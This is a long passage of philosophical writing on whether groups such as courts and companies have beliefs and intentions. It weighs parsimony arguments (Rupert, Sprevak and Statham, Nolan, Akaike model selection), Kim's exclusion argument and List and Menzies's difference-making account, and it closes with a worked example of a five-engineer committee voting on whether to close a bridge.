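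Pettit argues that if we can reliably interpret a group as an agent, nothing about its agency is fictional. This is his main answer to the claim that group agents are only a modelling device. Moen replies that successful interpretation is not enough when the members' attitudes explain the same behaviour. Sylvan might accept that the members' attitudes explain the behaviour and still disagree with Moen about what exists. On Sylvan's view, "the court believes that the defendant is liable" can be literally true, because the court's belief consists in the judges' attitudes. For Moen, the sentence is a convenient way of talking. Voting results cannot settle this disagreement, because Sylvan and Moen can both accept them in full.

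### Deducing a group's attitudes and explaining them

Philosophers who call group attitudes irreducible may mean that nobody can in practice deduce a group's attitudes from facts about its members, that nobody could do so even in principle, or that facts about the members do not explain what the group does.

The practical claim is false of a court with three judges and a known procedure, but probably true of a large company whose decisions involve thousands of people. It could become false of the company too if someone kept better records.

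The voting results show that no function from members' judgments to group judgments meets certain conditions. They do not establish the claim about what is possible in principle. The premise-based procedure is itself a function from members' judgments to group judgments, and it avoids the result by breaking one of the conditions. Alexander and Morley compare the situation to that of some differential equations, whose solutions exist but cannot be written using only elementary functions. Similarly, we cannot state what fixes the court's ruling using only the judges' opinions about liability, but we can if we also mention their other opinions and the rule they follow. Supervenience does not guarantee that we could always find such a statement for a more complicated group, but the theorem does not show that we couldn't.

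The explanatory indispensability argument needs the claim about explanation, and the fact that we could not deduce something beforehand does not establish that claim. Alexander and Morley illustrate this with John Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. No program can tell us, for every starting position, whether a given pattern will ever appear. Yet if the pattern does appear, we can explain how by running the game step by step from the start. Similarly, people who could not have predicted that the accounting body would copy an American standard can explain afterwards why it did.

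A successful deduction also does not always give us the explanation we want. Suppose someone could derive each of a company's decisions from a complete record of its employees. She might still not know which facts in the record mattered, or whether the company would have made the same decisions with different people in the same posts.

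## Whether explanations without group attitudes are simpler

Rupert thinks that once we have explained what Microsoft's employees thought, said and did, we don't need to add an intention of Microsoft itself. But simplicity can be measured in several ways. Sprevak and Statham apply three of them to Microsoft's development of an operating system, and argue that the explanation without group attitudes is not simpler on any of the three. This may seem surprising, since the group-level explanation keeps everything in the individual-level one and adds further cognitive states.

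### Fewer kinds of thing

*Qualitative parsimony* means positing fewer kinds of thing. A physicist who explains a result by a new kind of particle makes a theory less parsimonious in this sense than one who explains it by more electrons. Sprevak and Statham think the group-level explanation adds no new kind of thing, because it attributes an intention to Microsoft and we already accept that there are intentions, since people have them. They add that if the company's states were utterly unlike a person's, this would not be a hypothesis about group minds.

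The reply works only if the company's intention is the same kind of state as an executive's. Sprevak and Statham can assume this because it is part of the hypothesis they are comparing, but Rupert's work on natural kinds gives reasons to doubt it. A defender of group attitudes could follow List and define an intention by a minimal role that both companies and people can play. Microsoft's intention would then belong to a familiar kind, but a thermostat's setting might belong to it too. If she models the company's intention more closely on a person's, she has to show more about how companies work.

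Counting kinds of state is also a weak test. Someone who thinks that boilers bang because they are angry adds no new kind of state, since people get angry too. We reject this explanation because limescale explains the noise. So group attitudes could pass the test and still be open to Rupert's objection.

### Fewer things of each kind

*Quantitative parsimony* means positing fewer things of each kind, and the group-level explanation seems certain to do worse by this measure. But philosophers disagree about whether this matters. David Lewis wrote in 1973 that he recognised "no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony", although he did value positing fewer kinds of thing. If he was right, a theory that already includes intentions is no worse for positing an extra one.

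Nolan (1997), in *Quantitative Parsimony*, argues against Lewis from the history of science. In the 1920s and 1930s, physicists were puzzled that a radioactive nucleus undergoing beta decay lost more energy than the electron it emitted carried away. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an undetected neutral particle, later called the neutrino, carried off the rest. Two particles with half the missing energy each, or seventeen million with a seventeen-millionth each, would have explained the measurements just as well. Pauli and Enrico Fermi, who developed the theory, settled on one, and later experiments supported them. Each of these theories posits only one new kind of particle, so Nolan concludes that the number of particles matters as well as the number of kinds. He admits that a few historical cases are limited evidence, and he leaves open whether the principle extends to the social sciences.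 Jansson and Tallant (2017), in *Quantitative parsimony*, later offered a probabilistic justification for the principle, but only in particular episodes.

Physicists had missing energy to account for, and the question was how many neutrinos shared it, whereas Rupert thinks the individual-level explanation has no gap for Microsoft's intention to fill. Nolan distinguishes between having too many things and having things that explain nothing. Each of the seventeen million neutrinos would explain something, because without it a little energy would still be missing. A ban on things that explain nothing would therefore not exclude them, so Nolan treats that ban, which he finds almost self-evident, as a separate principle. Rupert's argument relies on something much closer to the ban, so he could agree with Lewis that numbers don't matter and still object to Microsoft's intention.

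Sprevak and Statham agree with Nolan that the number of things an explanation posits matters, but they deny that the group-level explanation posits more. They begin by arguing this for the company's cognitive architecture. To explain how so many people produced one operating system, an individual-level explanation already has to describe the executive, the teams, the stores of information and the rules that connect them. The group-level explanation identifies this same structure as a cognitive architecture, so it does not posit a second one.

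The individual-level explanation may likewise already include the company's intention. It does if the intention is just a certain pattern of attitudes, votes and rules among the employees. The intention then adds nothing to the count, which is Sylvan's redundant realism. Anything further would add to the count. List and Pettit could accept that the intention is such a pattern and insist only that we cannot readily describe it in terms of individuals, but then the irreducibility they defend concerns our descriptions more than what exists.

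For the company's beliefs and intentions, Sprevak and Statham argue instead that the total is already unlimited. Suppose that Microsoft's chief executive intends to develop a new operating system, believes that the company's finances require it, and wants to make as much money as possible for the company while he is in charge. He seems to have three states. If we counted every other employee's states in the same way and then added the company's, the group-level explanation would have the higher total.

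They think this treats beliefs too much like chairs. We can count chairs one by one because the presence of one tells us almost nothing about any other. But a man who believes his house has six rooms also believes it has more than three, even if he never thinks about it, because he would agree if asked. He also believes it has fewer than seven, fewer than eight, and so on without end. Similarly, a chief executive who intends to develop one new operating system intends to develop fewer than two, fewer than three, and so on. If the employees already have an unlimited number of beliefs and intentions, adding the company's does not increase the total.

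The problem with this argument is that it implies that counting beliefs could never give us a reason to posit fewer minds. A detective who thinks that twelve burglars robbed a house would be no less economical than one who thinks that a single burglar did, because the single burglar already has an unlimited number of beliefs. Nolan considers a similar difficulty. A philosopher who believes in numbers and sets already accepts infinitely many things, so a few million extra neutrinos might seem not to matter. Nolan answers that we should count each type of thing separately, because parsimony is a useful principle and counting everything together would make it almost useless.

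Sprevak and Statham cite this answer with approval. It does not directly refute them, since the infinity in their example is within one type, beliefs, rather than in an unrelated part of the theory. But Nolan's reasoning still applies. If counting dispositional beliefs makes every theory about minds equally simple, we should count something else.

One alternative is to compare what the explanations include without counting. We can pair every whole number with an even number, so in one sense there are equally many of each, but the whole numbers include all the even numbers and others besides. Similarly, the group-level explanation includes every state in the individual-level explanation and some further ones. Another alternative is to count *subjects*, the things that have beliefs, instead of beliefs. The individual-level explanation has one subject for each person involved, and the group-level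 explanation has at least one more.

Group attitudes make an explanation less simple on either approach, though perhaps only slightly. Nolan remarks that thirty extra entities are not very significant in a theory that already has billions, but are significant in a theory that has only one. Similarly, one more subject hardly matters in an explanation that already mentions thousands of employees. The explanation would be much less simple if every collection of employees counted as a subject, because even a team of twenty contains over a million groups of two or more. List and Pettit keep the number down by counting only organised groups that maintain a consistent set of views.

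Even if the group-level explanation posits more, this may not justify rejecting it. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, points out that A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone, whatever the evidence. So an explanation that describes the employees and makes no claim about group attitudes is at least as probable as one that adds them. But this supports only what Sober calls the "razor of silence", the principle that we should be agnostic about B when we have no evidence for it. It does not support the "razor of denial", the principle that we should conclude that B is false. Rupert tentatively concludes that group cognitive states do not exist, so he needs more than the fact that his explanation claims less. He might argue, for example, that if there were such states, social scientists would probably have found something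 they explain by now.

### More elegant theories

The third measure, *elegance*, concerns how we state an explanation, not how much it posits. One way to be elegant is to use few primitive (undefined) terms. Metaphysicians call this *ideological parsimony* (see Finocchiaro 2020). Sprevak and Statham argue that the group-level explanation needs no extra primitive terms. Anyone who proposes that Microsoft has a belief has to explain what that means, which defines the new term.

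But a definition may undermine the view List and Pettit want to defend. If we define "Microsoft intends" in terms of employees, equipment and rules, we can in principle replace it wherever it occurs, and talk about the company becomes an abbreviation for talk about individuals. If we can't define it, it is an extra primitive term after all. List's functionalism avoids both problems because it defines intention once, by its role, and applies the term to both people and companies. But a critic can still ask whether Microsoft has any state that plays that role.

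Elegance can also mean brevity. Sprevak and Statham imagine that the company uses information from a hard drive. To explain this at the individual level, we have to describe how the drive stores the information, how an employee reads, understands and comes to accept it, and how this affects what the company does. At the group level, we can just say that the company retrieved the information from its long-term memory. They compare this with Andy Clark and David Chalmers's example of Otto, a man who uses a notebook to find his way to a museum. If we count the notebook as part of Otto's memory, we can leave out his beliefs about what is in it, which Clark and Chalmers consider "one step too many".

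Sprevak and Statham, however, began with a group-level explanation that keeps all the individual-level detail. To save the words needed to describe how the employee used the hard drive, the explanation must leave those details out, and then it will not explain why the company failed to act on a file that someone mistranslated. An individualist can use the same shorthand anyway, writing that the company looked up the figures and meaning only that one employee did so and told the others. Moen, who regards group agents as useful fictions, could be just as brief.

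Sprevak and Statham conclude from the three comparisons only that simplicity is not enough reason to reject group minds. They allow that an individual-level explanation may be better in particular cases, and that there may be other good arguments against group minds.

### Do derivative things count?

Some philosophers think that a theory can posit more things without being any worse for it. In *What Not to Multiply Without Necessity* (2015), Jonathan Schaffer proposes replacing Ockham's razor with the Laser, a principle that forbids multiplying *fundamental* entities without necessity. Roughly, a thing is fundamental if it does not exist because of anything more basic, and otherwise it is derivative. A table is derivative if it exists because certain particles are arranged in a certain way. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra explain in *The Razor and the Laser* that, on Schaffer's principle,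 not everything a theory is committed to counts against it. A theory that includes tables is committed to them, but it is no worse than if it included only the particles.

If Microsoft has its intention because of what its employees think and how the company organises them, the intention is derivative. On Schaffer's principle, positing it would then not make a theory less parsimonious. Supervenience alone does not quite show that group attitudes are derivative, since they could differ only when facts about the members differ, yet not exist because of those facts. But List and Pettit think a group consists of nothing more than its organised members, so they could probably also accept that group attitudes are derivative. This would answer the objection that group attitudes are an extravagance, but it would not give a positive reason to believe in them. By the same principle, a theory could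 posit derivative attitudes for each of the million or so groups that can be formed from a team of twenty and be no less parsimonious.

The principle is also controversial. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra argue against Schaffer's case for it, and Baron and Tallant (2018), in *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity*, oppose revisions to the razor more generally. *Why Ockham's Razor should be preferred to the Laser* describes two cases of theory choice that it says the Razor handles better.

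Rupert would probably say that none of this answers his question, which is what properties help cause intelligent behaviour. Positing a property might make a theory no less simple even if the property has no effects of its own, as may be true of the mass of the rigid body in his example. He could accept that Microsoft has some derivative state of this sort and still deny that it is cognitive. Understood this way, his argument depends on the claim that individuals alone produce the behaviour, and we cannot test that claim by counting what each explanation posits.

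### Simplicity as a guide to prediction

Statisticians have a different reason to prefer simple theories. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories...*, introduced philosophers to a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that connects simplicity with prediction. The result applies to models with *adjustable parameters*, numbers we choose to make the model fit our data. A model with more parameters can fit the data more closely, but it may also fit accidental features of the data that will not recur. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, and an overfitted model predicts new data badly.

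Akaike proved, under fairly general assumptions, that we can estimate a model's predictive accuracy as follows:

*estimated accuracy = log Pr(data | the model with its best-fitting parameters) − k*

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term rewards a model for making the existing data probable, and the second penalises it for complexity.

Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, illustrates this with invented numbers of lung cancer cases in four groups of 1,000 people:

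| | Exposed to asbestos | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 50 | 30 |
| Non-smokers | 20 | 3 |

A model with four parameters can fit these figures perfectly. It has a baseline risk, an effect of smoking, an effect of asbestos and an additional effect for people exposed to both. Leaving out the additional effect makes the fit slightly worse. In natural logarithms, the first term of the formula falls by less than 0.1, but the model gains 1 from having one fewer parameter, so we should expect it to predict better. If we ignored asbestos, we would gain 2 from having two fewer parameters but lose nearly 10 from the first term.

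On this approach, simplicity is more than a matter of taste, and it depends on how many parameters a model has rather than how many things it mentions. Sober points out that Akaike's formula takes no account of the number of causes, or of kinds of cause, unless they change the number of parameters. Suppose many genes affect an animal's chance of survival, and each favourable copy raises it by the same amount. A model of this needs only two parameters, the baseline chance and the size of the increase, however many genes there are. So an explanation that mentions Microsoft as well as its employees is not necessarily more complex in this sense. To find out whether it is, we have to compare how many parameters we would need with and without the company's attitudes.

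### Thirty links or eleven

Sober applies this approach to a debate about whether chimpanzees form beliefs about what others can see. In experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. The subordinate tended to choose food that an opaque barrier hid from the dominant, but showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent. It was also more likely to take food if only it had been present when the researchers put the food out. We could explain these results by a separate belief about the physical situation in each experiment, or by a single type of belief about whether the dominant had seen the food. In Sober's example models, the first explanation has six parameters and the second has two.

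The saving can be greater when the same state has several causes and several effects. Suppose a software company receives five kinds of information: sales figures, customer complaints, news about a rival's product, hardware manufacturers' plans and a consultant's report. It makes six kinds of decision, about hiring, budgets, suppliers, advertising, staff training and which old products to drop. If each kind of information affects each kind of decision directly, we need 5 × 6 = 30 links, each with a strength to estimate. If instead all the information affects one state, such as the company's belief that its operating system will soon be obsolete, and this state affects all the decisions, we need only 5 + 6 = 11 links.

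With only one kind of information and one kind of decision, the intermediate state would increase the number of links from one to two. With two of each, we would need four links either way. A single decision, such as offering Sally a job, is therefore a poor test of whether positing a company attitude helps. Sober makes a related point about evidence. We cannot tell whether any state comes between a stimulus and a response if we know only how often one leads to the other. We may be able to tell if the stimulus leads to two responses, because a single state that causes both should make them occur together even when we hold the stimulus fixed.

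We could look for this pattern in a company by comparing periods in which it had the same information about its market but made different decisions. If hiring and advertising still rose and fell together, this would suggest that both depended on one judgment. If they varied independently, it would be more likely that the heads of the two departments had decided separately.

The model with eleven links is also more restrictive than the model with thirty, because it implies that information affects decisions only through the intermediate state. If the effects are proportional, and news about a rival changes hiring twice as much as complaints do, it must also change advertising twice as much. But the people who run advertising might care mostly about complaints, while those who run hiring care mostly about sales. The model with eleven links would then fit badly, and the other might score better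 despite having nineteen more links. By this standard, including a group belief is justified if the model that includes it fits nearly as well with fewer parameters, so that we can expect it to predict the company's later decisions better. Sprevak and Statham do not test this, and Rupert's argument does not show that no group could meet the standard.

According to *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, balancing fit against simplicity leads to good inferences only when we have a reason, independent of the current data, to consider the models we are comparing. So it would not be enough to search a company's records until we found a variable that happened to connect the information with the decisions. A policy that the company announced before it made the decisions would be a better candidate.

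### What the intermediate state might be

Even if the model with eleven links does predict better, we would not know that its intermediate state was a belief. *Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews 2016) raises a similar problem about chimpanzees. A subordinate chimpanzee might think about what the dominant can see, or only about whether the food is in the dominant's direct line of gaze, which is a fact about positions and barriers. Even seeing and hearing have something non-mental in common, because both involve detecting something, and litmus paper can detect acid without having a mind. If the subordinate grouped situations by line of gaze or detection, we could connect the same situations with the same behaviour using no more parameters.

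In the chimpanzee debate, both sides agree that the intermediate state is a thought but disagree about what it is a thought about. In a company, the intermediate state may not be a thought at all. The price of copper, for example, depends on strikes, new mines and transport costs, and it affects what builders, electricians and manufacturers buy. A model that connects these causes to the buyers through the price needs fewer links than one that connects each cause to each buyer. But a price is not a belief, and List does not count even a betting market as a believer. In the software company, a figure in the budget or a paragraph in a strategy document might connect the information to the decisions in the same way.

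Better prediction also does not show that everything in the model exists. Sober notes that Akaike's method estimates how accurately a model will predict, so it can favour a model we know to be false over one we know to be true. Moen could therefore use the model with eleven links and still regard the company's belief as a fiction. Sober adds that we can treat a model of lung cancer as only a tool for prediction without doubting that smoking and asbestos exist, and that the same is true of models that mention beliefs. But we have other evidence that people smoke and have beliefs, whereas the existence of the company's belief is the point in dispute.

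The intermediate state might also be one person's belief. If one executive read all the information and made all the decisions, her belief would connect them and we would still need only eleven links. Bryce Huebner, who defends the existence of group minds, thinks we should not posit a collective mental state in such a case. In a review of Huebner's *Macrocognition*, Wringe describes three situations that Huebner excludes: an organisation serves the goals of a few powerful people, its behaviour results from individuals following simple rules, or its members already have the same kind of capacity we want to attribute to the group. Huebner denies that the Manhattan Project's laboratories at Oak Ridge had collective mental states because he thinks their structure served Robert Oppenheimer's goals. He is more willing to attribute such states to particle physicists at CERN. His third restriction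 seems to rule out the court in the liability case, since each judge can form a belief about liability herself.

Wringe objects that these restrictions treat mental states only as things we posit to explain behaviour. Someone dealing with the laboratories at Oak Ridge might have good reason to treat them as an agent, even if Oppenheimer's goals explained what they did. But that reason would be practical, and would not show that the intermediate state in a predictive model belongs to the group.

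An individualist could also put several people's attitudes in the middle of the model. If the managers of the software company all accept, for the purposes of their work, that its operating system will soon be obsolete, their shared acceptance could connect the five kinds of information with the six kinds of decision. We could represent it by a single variable and would again need only eleven links. We therefore could not tell from the number of links whether the variable stood for the company's belief or the managers' acceptance.

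## Whether a group attitude can explain what its members already explain

Rupert's argument against attributing an intention to Microsoft might also count against attributing intentions to people. A person's neurons explain her behaviour, which might seem to leave her intentions with nothing to explain. The cognitive scientists Robert Goldstone and Todd Gureckis raised this objection in 2009, and Bryce Huebner had made a similar one in 2008. Hardly anyone accepts that people have no beliefs or intentions, so if Rupert's argument implies this, something must be wrong with it.

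### Would the razor remove individual minds too?

Rupert replies in part that we have evidence of our own minds that does not depend on what they explain. He does not want to rely too much on introspection, because psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they acted. But he needs very little from it, since a man can be wrong about which motive led him to buy a car and still be right that he has motives.

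Rupert finds further support in two theories of how we understand other people. On one, we imagine ourselves in their place and see what we would do, which requires some access to our own mental states. On the other, we apply an everyday theory of the mind to everyone, including ourselves. This everyday theory gives us no special access to our own states, but it predicts other people's behaviour well, which is evidence that the states it mentions exist.

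Defenders of group minds can also appeal to successful prediction. We predict what companies and governments will do by attributing aims to them, and List treats the success of economists' models of firms as a reason to believe in group agents. Rupert therefore has to explain why successful prediction counts for more with individuals than with groups. He answers that a company's staff have their own beliefs and aims, which already explain what the company does.

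This answer relies on a distinction between removing one thing from a domain and removing the whole domain. Once astronomers accept that there are planets, they should not posit an extra one to explain an orbit that the known planets already explain. Whether there are planets at all, or only atoms, is a different question. Similarly, Rupert assumes that there are cognitive states and asks which things have them. If the employees' states are enough to explain Sally's hiring, we should not attribute a further state to Microsoft.

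Explaining people's behaviour by their neurons instead of their beliefs, by contrast, would remove psychology itself. Rupert thinks we have good reason not to do that, because psychologists find patterns in behaviour that no other science can express naturally. For example, people who believe a building is on fire tend to leave it, but their brain activity may vary so much that a neuroscientist could describe what they have in common only with a long, miscellaneous list.

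List and Pettit argue that if we can resist reducing a person's attitudes to her biology, we can also resist reducing a group's attitudes to its members'. Rupert rejects the comparison in his 2019 paper. He says that beliefs and neurons are different kinds of thing, but that defenders of group beliefs take a group's belief to be the same kind of thing as a member's. He thinks this leaves them with a dilemma. If they do not connect the group's states with the members', the group's states are mysterious and do not fit with the rest of science. If they do, they are positing more cognitive states than they need.

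This reply is hard to combine with Rupert's doubts about natural kinds. If a firm's "belief" is not the same kind of state as a person's, it does not duplicate anything its employees have, so a rule against duplicates does not apply. Rupert would need a different argument against someone who claimed only that firms have states somewhat like beliefs.

Huebner also gives a version of the objection that stays within psychology. Cognitive scientists attribute representations to parts of a person's cognitive system, and a part may represent the same thing the person believes. If the members' beliefs make the group's belief redundant, the parts' representations should make the person's belief redundant too. Rupert accepts this consequence. He does not think people have a separate level of personal states, because he takes individual cognition to be only the activity of the mechanisms in a person's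 cognitive system. He adds that most philosophers who believe in a personal level think its states differ in kind from those of the parts.

Rupert's position is consistent, but it gives parsimony a smaller role. If Sally can have beliefs that are just the activity of her mechanisms, a redundant realist can say that Microsoft has beliefs that are just the activity of its employees. Rupert would presumably answer that Sally's mechanisms form an integrated cognitive architecture, while Microsoft's employees do not. That may be true, but parsimony cannot establish it, because it is a claim about how companies work.

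### Shoemaker on patterns and Sprevak on realization

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker suggested to Rupert that if distinctive patterns justify a belief in psychology, distinctive patterns in what groups do might justify a belief in group attitudes. Rupert replies that a pattern matters when it reveals a new kind of phenomenon. If a group-level pattern is a straightforward combination of patterns in the members' cognitive states, he thinks nothing is left to explain.

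How straightforward the combination is depends on the group. A committee that always votes by majority is an easy case. But suppose a company refuses to sell on credit for thirty years. At first the founder decides this alone, later a board votes for it, and later still a sales department follows a manual that none of its staff wrote. No single person's belief or count of votes lasted all thirty years. A list of what the employees thought and did in each period begins to look like the miscellaneous list of brain states. Rupert could point out that everything on the company's list is at least psychological. But the argument against reducing beliefs to neurons was that the items on the list had nothing else in common, and that might be true here too.

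Mark Sprevak suggested to Rupert that the states of individuals might realize the states of a group, as many philosophers think neurons realize beliefs. Both kinds of state could then exist, and we would understand how the individuals' states determine the group's. Rupert answers that philosophers of science use realization to relate different domains, each with its own laws. He thinks using it within the single domain of cognition "muddies such a picture to no good end", and that we would need much independent evidence before doing so.

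Realization within a single domain is possible. When a modern computer runs a program that imitates an old games console, states of the computer's own memory realize states of the console's imitated memory. Both sets of states are computational, but a programmer who wants to know why a game crashed may learn more from the imitated memory than from the real one. This example does not show that anything similar happens in companies, so Rupert can still ask for evidence that it does.

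Rupert leans toward a less orthodox view, on which realization ties a higher-level state so closely to a lower-level one that the higher-level state is never autonomous. Only a pattern that lower-level states did *not* realize would then give us a reason to believe in a new domain. He mostly sets this view aside because few others share it. It would also revive the objection about neurons, since a person's beliefs would not be autonomous either if neurons realize them.

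### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim developed an influential argument of this sort about individual minds. Suppose a woman intends to raise her arm, and it rises. Kim assumes that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, which here is presumably the brain state on which her intention supervenes. He then applies the *exclusion principle*: if a property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect. So unless her intention is identical to that brain state, it did not cause her arm to rise.

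We can make a parallel argument about groups by replacing the brain with the members. The facts about the members are sufficient for what the group does, and the group's attitude supervenes on those facts, so the attitude causes nothing. According to a review of *Macrocognition* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Huebner thinks that any theory that grounds a group's mental states in its members' mental states, including List and Pettit's, faces this difficulty. The group's conduct would have more causes than it needs, and the group's own state would seem to be the superfluous one.

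The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes several kinds of reply to Kim, including some that revise his view of events and properties and others that revise his view of causation. Pettit and List have each helped develop a reply that reconsiders how a property can be relevant to an effect.

In *Program Explanation* (2024), first published in 1990, Frank Jackson and Pettit hold that a property can be relevant to an effect without helping to produce it. List and Pettit illustrate this in their book with a closed flask that breaks when the water inside it boils. One molecule strikes the glass and cracks it. The boiling does not itself strike the glass, but it more or less guarantees that some molecule will. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the boiling *programs for* the crack. Someone who knew only which molecule cracked the glass would not know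 that another would have done so in its absence. Similarly, Microsoft's intention to build an operating system might guarantee that somebody would hire programmers, even if the people who hired Sally had all been away that month.

Bliss and Fernandez (2023), in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, argue that this account works for scientific explanations that cite *higher-level* properties but not for those that cite *higher-order* ones. On a common way of drawing the distinction, a higher-level property belongs to a whole and not to its parts, as boiling does. A thing has a higher-order property by having some other property that plays a certain role. Functionalists define beliefs by their roles, so beliefs seem to be higher-order, and the account might then fail for the beliefs of people and companies alike. Anyone who accepts the account also concedes something to Rupert,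 who counts a state as cognitive only if it contributes to *producing* intelligent behaviour.

### Causes as difference-makers

List and the philosopher Peter Menzies go further and argue that a higher-level state can be a cause when the state that realizes it is not. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, published in 2009, treat a cause as a *difference-maker*. A property makes a difference to an effect if two conditions hold in all situations relevantly similar to the actual one:

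- If the property is present, the effect occurs.
- If the property is absent, the effect does not occur.

They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at all and only red things, and it pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson is sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target, so the difference-maker is the target's redness rather than its being crimson. The exclusion principle would wrongly rule out redness as a cause because redness supervenes on crimson.

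A cause can also be too general. Suppose a drug cures an illness only at doses of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. Taking *at least* 150 mg made the difference. "Exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because 200 mg would also have cured him, and "more than 50 mg" is too general, because 100 mg would not have.

List and Menzies apply the same reasoning to an experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded neurons in a part of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach for particular targets. A computer program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5 per cent of the time. Many different sequences of firing can produce the same average, and so realize the same intention. If the neurons had fired in a slightly different sequence, the monkey would still have had the intention and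 reached for the same target. List and Menzies conclude that the intention, not the exact sequence, caused the movement.

Kim could reply that by a cause he means something that produces its effect. List and Menzies object that he never explains what production is. If production means only that the effect reliably follows, it is not causation. A man who takes contraceptive pills will reliably not become pregnant, but the pills make no difference. Their objection may not persuade someone who thinks we understand production well enough from ordinary pushes and collisions.

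On this account, the lower-level property is sometimes the one that makes the difference. If the trainer had taught the pigeon to peck only at crimson things, it would peck at a target because the target was crimson, not because it was red. There can also be a difference-maker at both levels at once. List and Menzies show that a higher-level cause excludes its realizer just when the causal relation is *realization-insensitive*, which means that the effect would still have occurred after some small change in how the higher-level state was realized. They think we usually expect causes to be insensitive in this way. In an example from David Lewis, his letter of recommendation wins someone a job, and the rival candidate goes to another city, marries there and has descendants who would not otherwise have existed. We hesitate to say that the letter caused a descendant's death, because so many small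 changes would have broken the chain of events.

In a 2015 review, Himmelreich complained that Rupert does not use the tools from this debate. Rupert answers that they apply to properties from different families, such as neural and mental ones, whereas individual and group beliefs would belong to the same family. But List and Menzies's two conditions do not require the properties to come from different families, and redness and crimson are both colours. A better reason for caution about applying them to groups is that a single target is both crimson and red, whereas in a company the employees have one set of attitudes and the company is meant to have another.

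List and Kai Spiekermann extend the account to social science in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science* (2013). They accept that the facts about individuals and their relations fix all the social facts, but deny that the best explanation always mentions individuals. They think a holistic explanation is called for when a system has properties at a higher level than the individual, many different arrangements of individuals can realize those properties, and the properties have the same effects whichever arrangement realizes them. If the effects depend on the particular arrangement, we need to describe the individuals. These conditions cover social properties of every kind, including some that aren't attitudes, such as how closely the people in a network are connected.

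### A test that cannot work

One might try to settle the matter by collecting all the facts about the members and seeing whether the group's attitude improves our predictions. Let *M* be the complete facts about the members and their relations, including the rules they follow. Let *G* be the group's attitude and *B* some behaviour that we want to predict. If group attitudes supervene on the members, then *M* fixes *G*. Whenever the members are in a particular condition, the group has the attitude that goes with it. So "the members are in this condition" and "the members are in this condition and the group has this attitude" are true in exactly the same situations. It follows that

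*P(B | M, G) = P(B | M)*

for any behaviour *B*. Once we have the complete facts about the members, adding the group's attitude can never change the probability.

The derivation does not depend on anything special about groups, so it does not prove that group attitudes explain nothing, though Rupert's side might take it that way. If a person's brain and surroundings fix her intentions, her intentions would also add nothing to a prediction based on a complete description of her brain and surroundings. The equation holds whether or not *G* is a cause, so it is not evidence for or against *G* being one.

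Incomplete records can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose a researcher knows each judge's view on liability but not on causation or duty. She will predict what happens to the defendant better if she also knows the court's ruling, because the ruling depends on the judges' views on all three issues. But the ruling may help only because it gives her information about the judges that her records lack.

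A more useful question is whether *G* makes the remaining details of *M* irrelevant:

*P(B | M, G) = P(B | G)*

Supervenience does not guarantee this equation, which holds only if the behaviour is equally likely under every arrangement of the members that realizes the same group attitude. We also need to know that the behaviour changes when the attitude does. For evidence, we have to compare cases in which the members differ but the group's attitude is the same with cases in which the group's attitude differs. We cannot change the group's attitude while leaving everything about the members as it was, so any experiment that changes *G* also changes *M*.

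### A committee of five

Suppose five engineers vote on whether a bridge is unsafe. If at least three vote yes, their committee resolves that it is unsafe, and the city's staff close it. Otherwise the staff leave it open. Each engineer can vote in two ways, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of votes.

| Yes votes | Number of patterns | Do the staff close the bridge? | Could one engineer reverse this by voting differently? |
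|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 5 | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | No | No |

The staff close the bridge in exactly the 16 patterns that produce the resolution. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cath vote yes, while Dan and Eve vote no. This pattern is sufficient for the closure, but the staff would also have closed the bridge in 15 of the 31 other patterns, including the one where Dan votes yes as well. The exact pattern is like the pigeon's crimson target, and the resolution is like its redness.

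If all 32 voting patterns are equally likely, the probability of closure is one half. It rises to 1 once we know how everyone voted, and learning that the committee passed the resolution cannot raise it further. But it is also 1 if we know only that the committee passed the resolution. If we know only that the members did not vote in this exact pattern, the probability is still 15/31, or about 48 per cent. If we know that the committee did not pass the resolution, it is zero.

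An individual vote can also make a difference. If we hold the other votes fixed, Ann's, Bob's and Cath's votes were each decisive. In ten of the 16 voting patterns that close the bridge, exactly three engineers vote in favour, and each of their votes is decisive. In the other six, four or five vote in favour, and no single engineer could have kept the bridge open by voting differently.

These answers depend on which alternatives we count as relevantly similar. If Dan and Eve would never have voted yes, the only realistic alternatives to the actual pattern have fewer than three yes votes. In all of them the staff would have left the bridge open, so the exact pattern makes a difference too. To decide between these descriptions, we need to know how the engineers might really have voted, which we cannot work out from the arithmetic.

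The example also shows how the resolution could be irrelevant. Suppose the staff pay attention only to Ann, who chairs the committee. They still close the bridge in 16 patterns, but not the same 16. In five of them, Ann votes yes and loses, and the staff close the bridge anyway. In five other patterns, the committee passes the resolution against her vote and the staff do nothing. To find out whether the staff are following Ann or the committee, a researcher would have to look at the votes Ann lost.

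### "At least three voted yes"

An eliminativist about group attitudes can accept all of this. She can say that the difference was made by the fact that at least three engineers voted yes. This was true in the same 16 patterns, so it meets List and Menzies's conditions just as well as the resolution does. It leaves out irrelevant details about who voted which way, as "at least 150 mg" leaves out the exact dose. But it is a fact about five people's votes, not a mental state.

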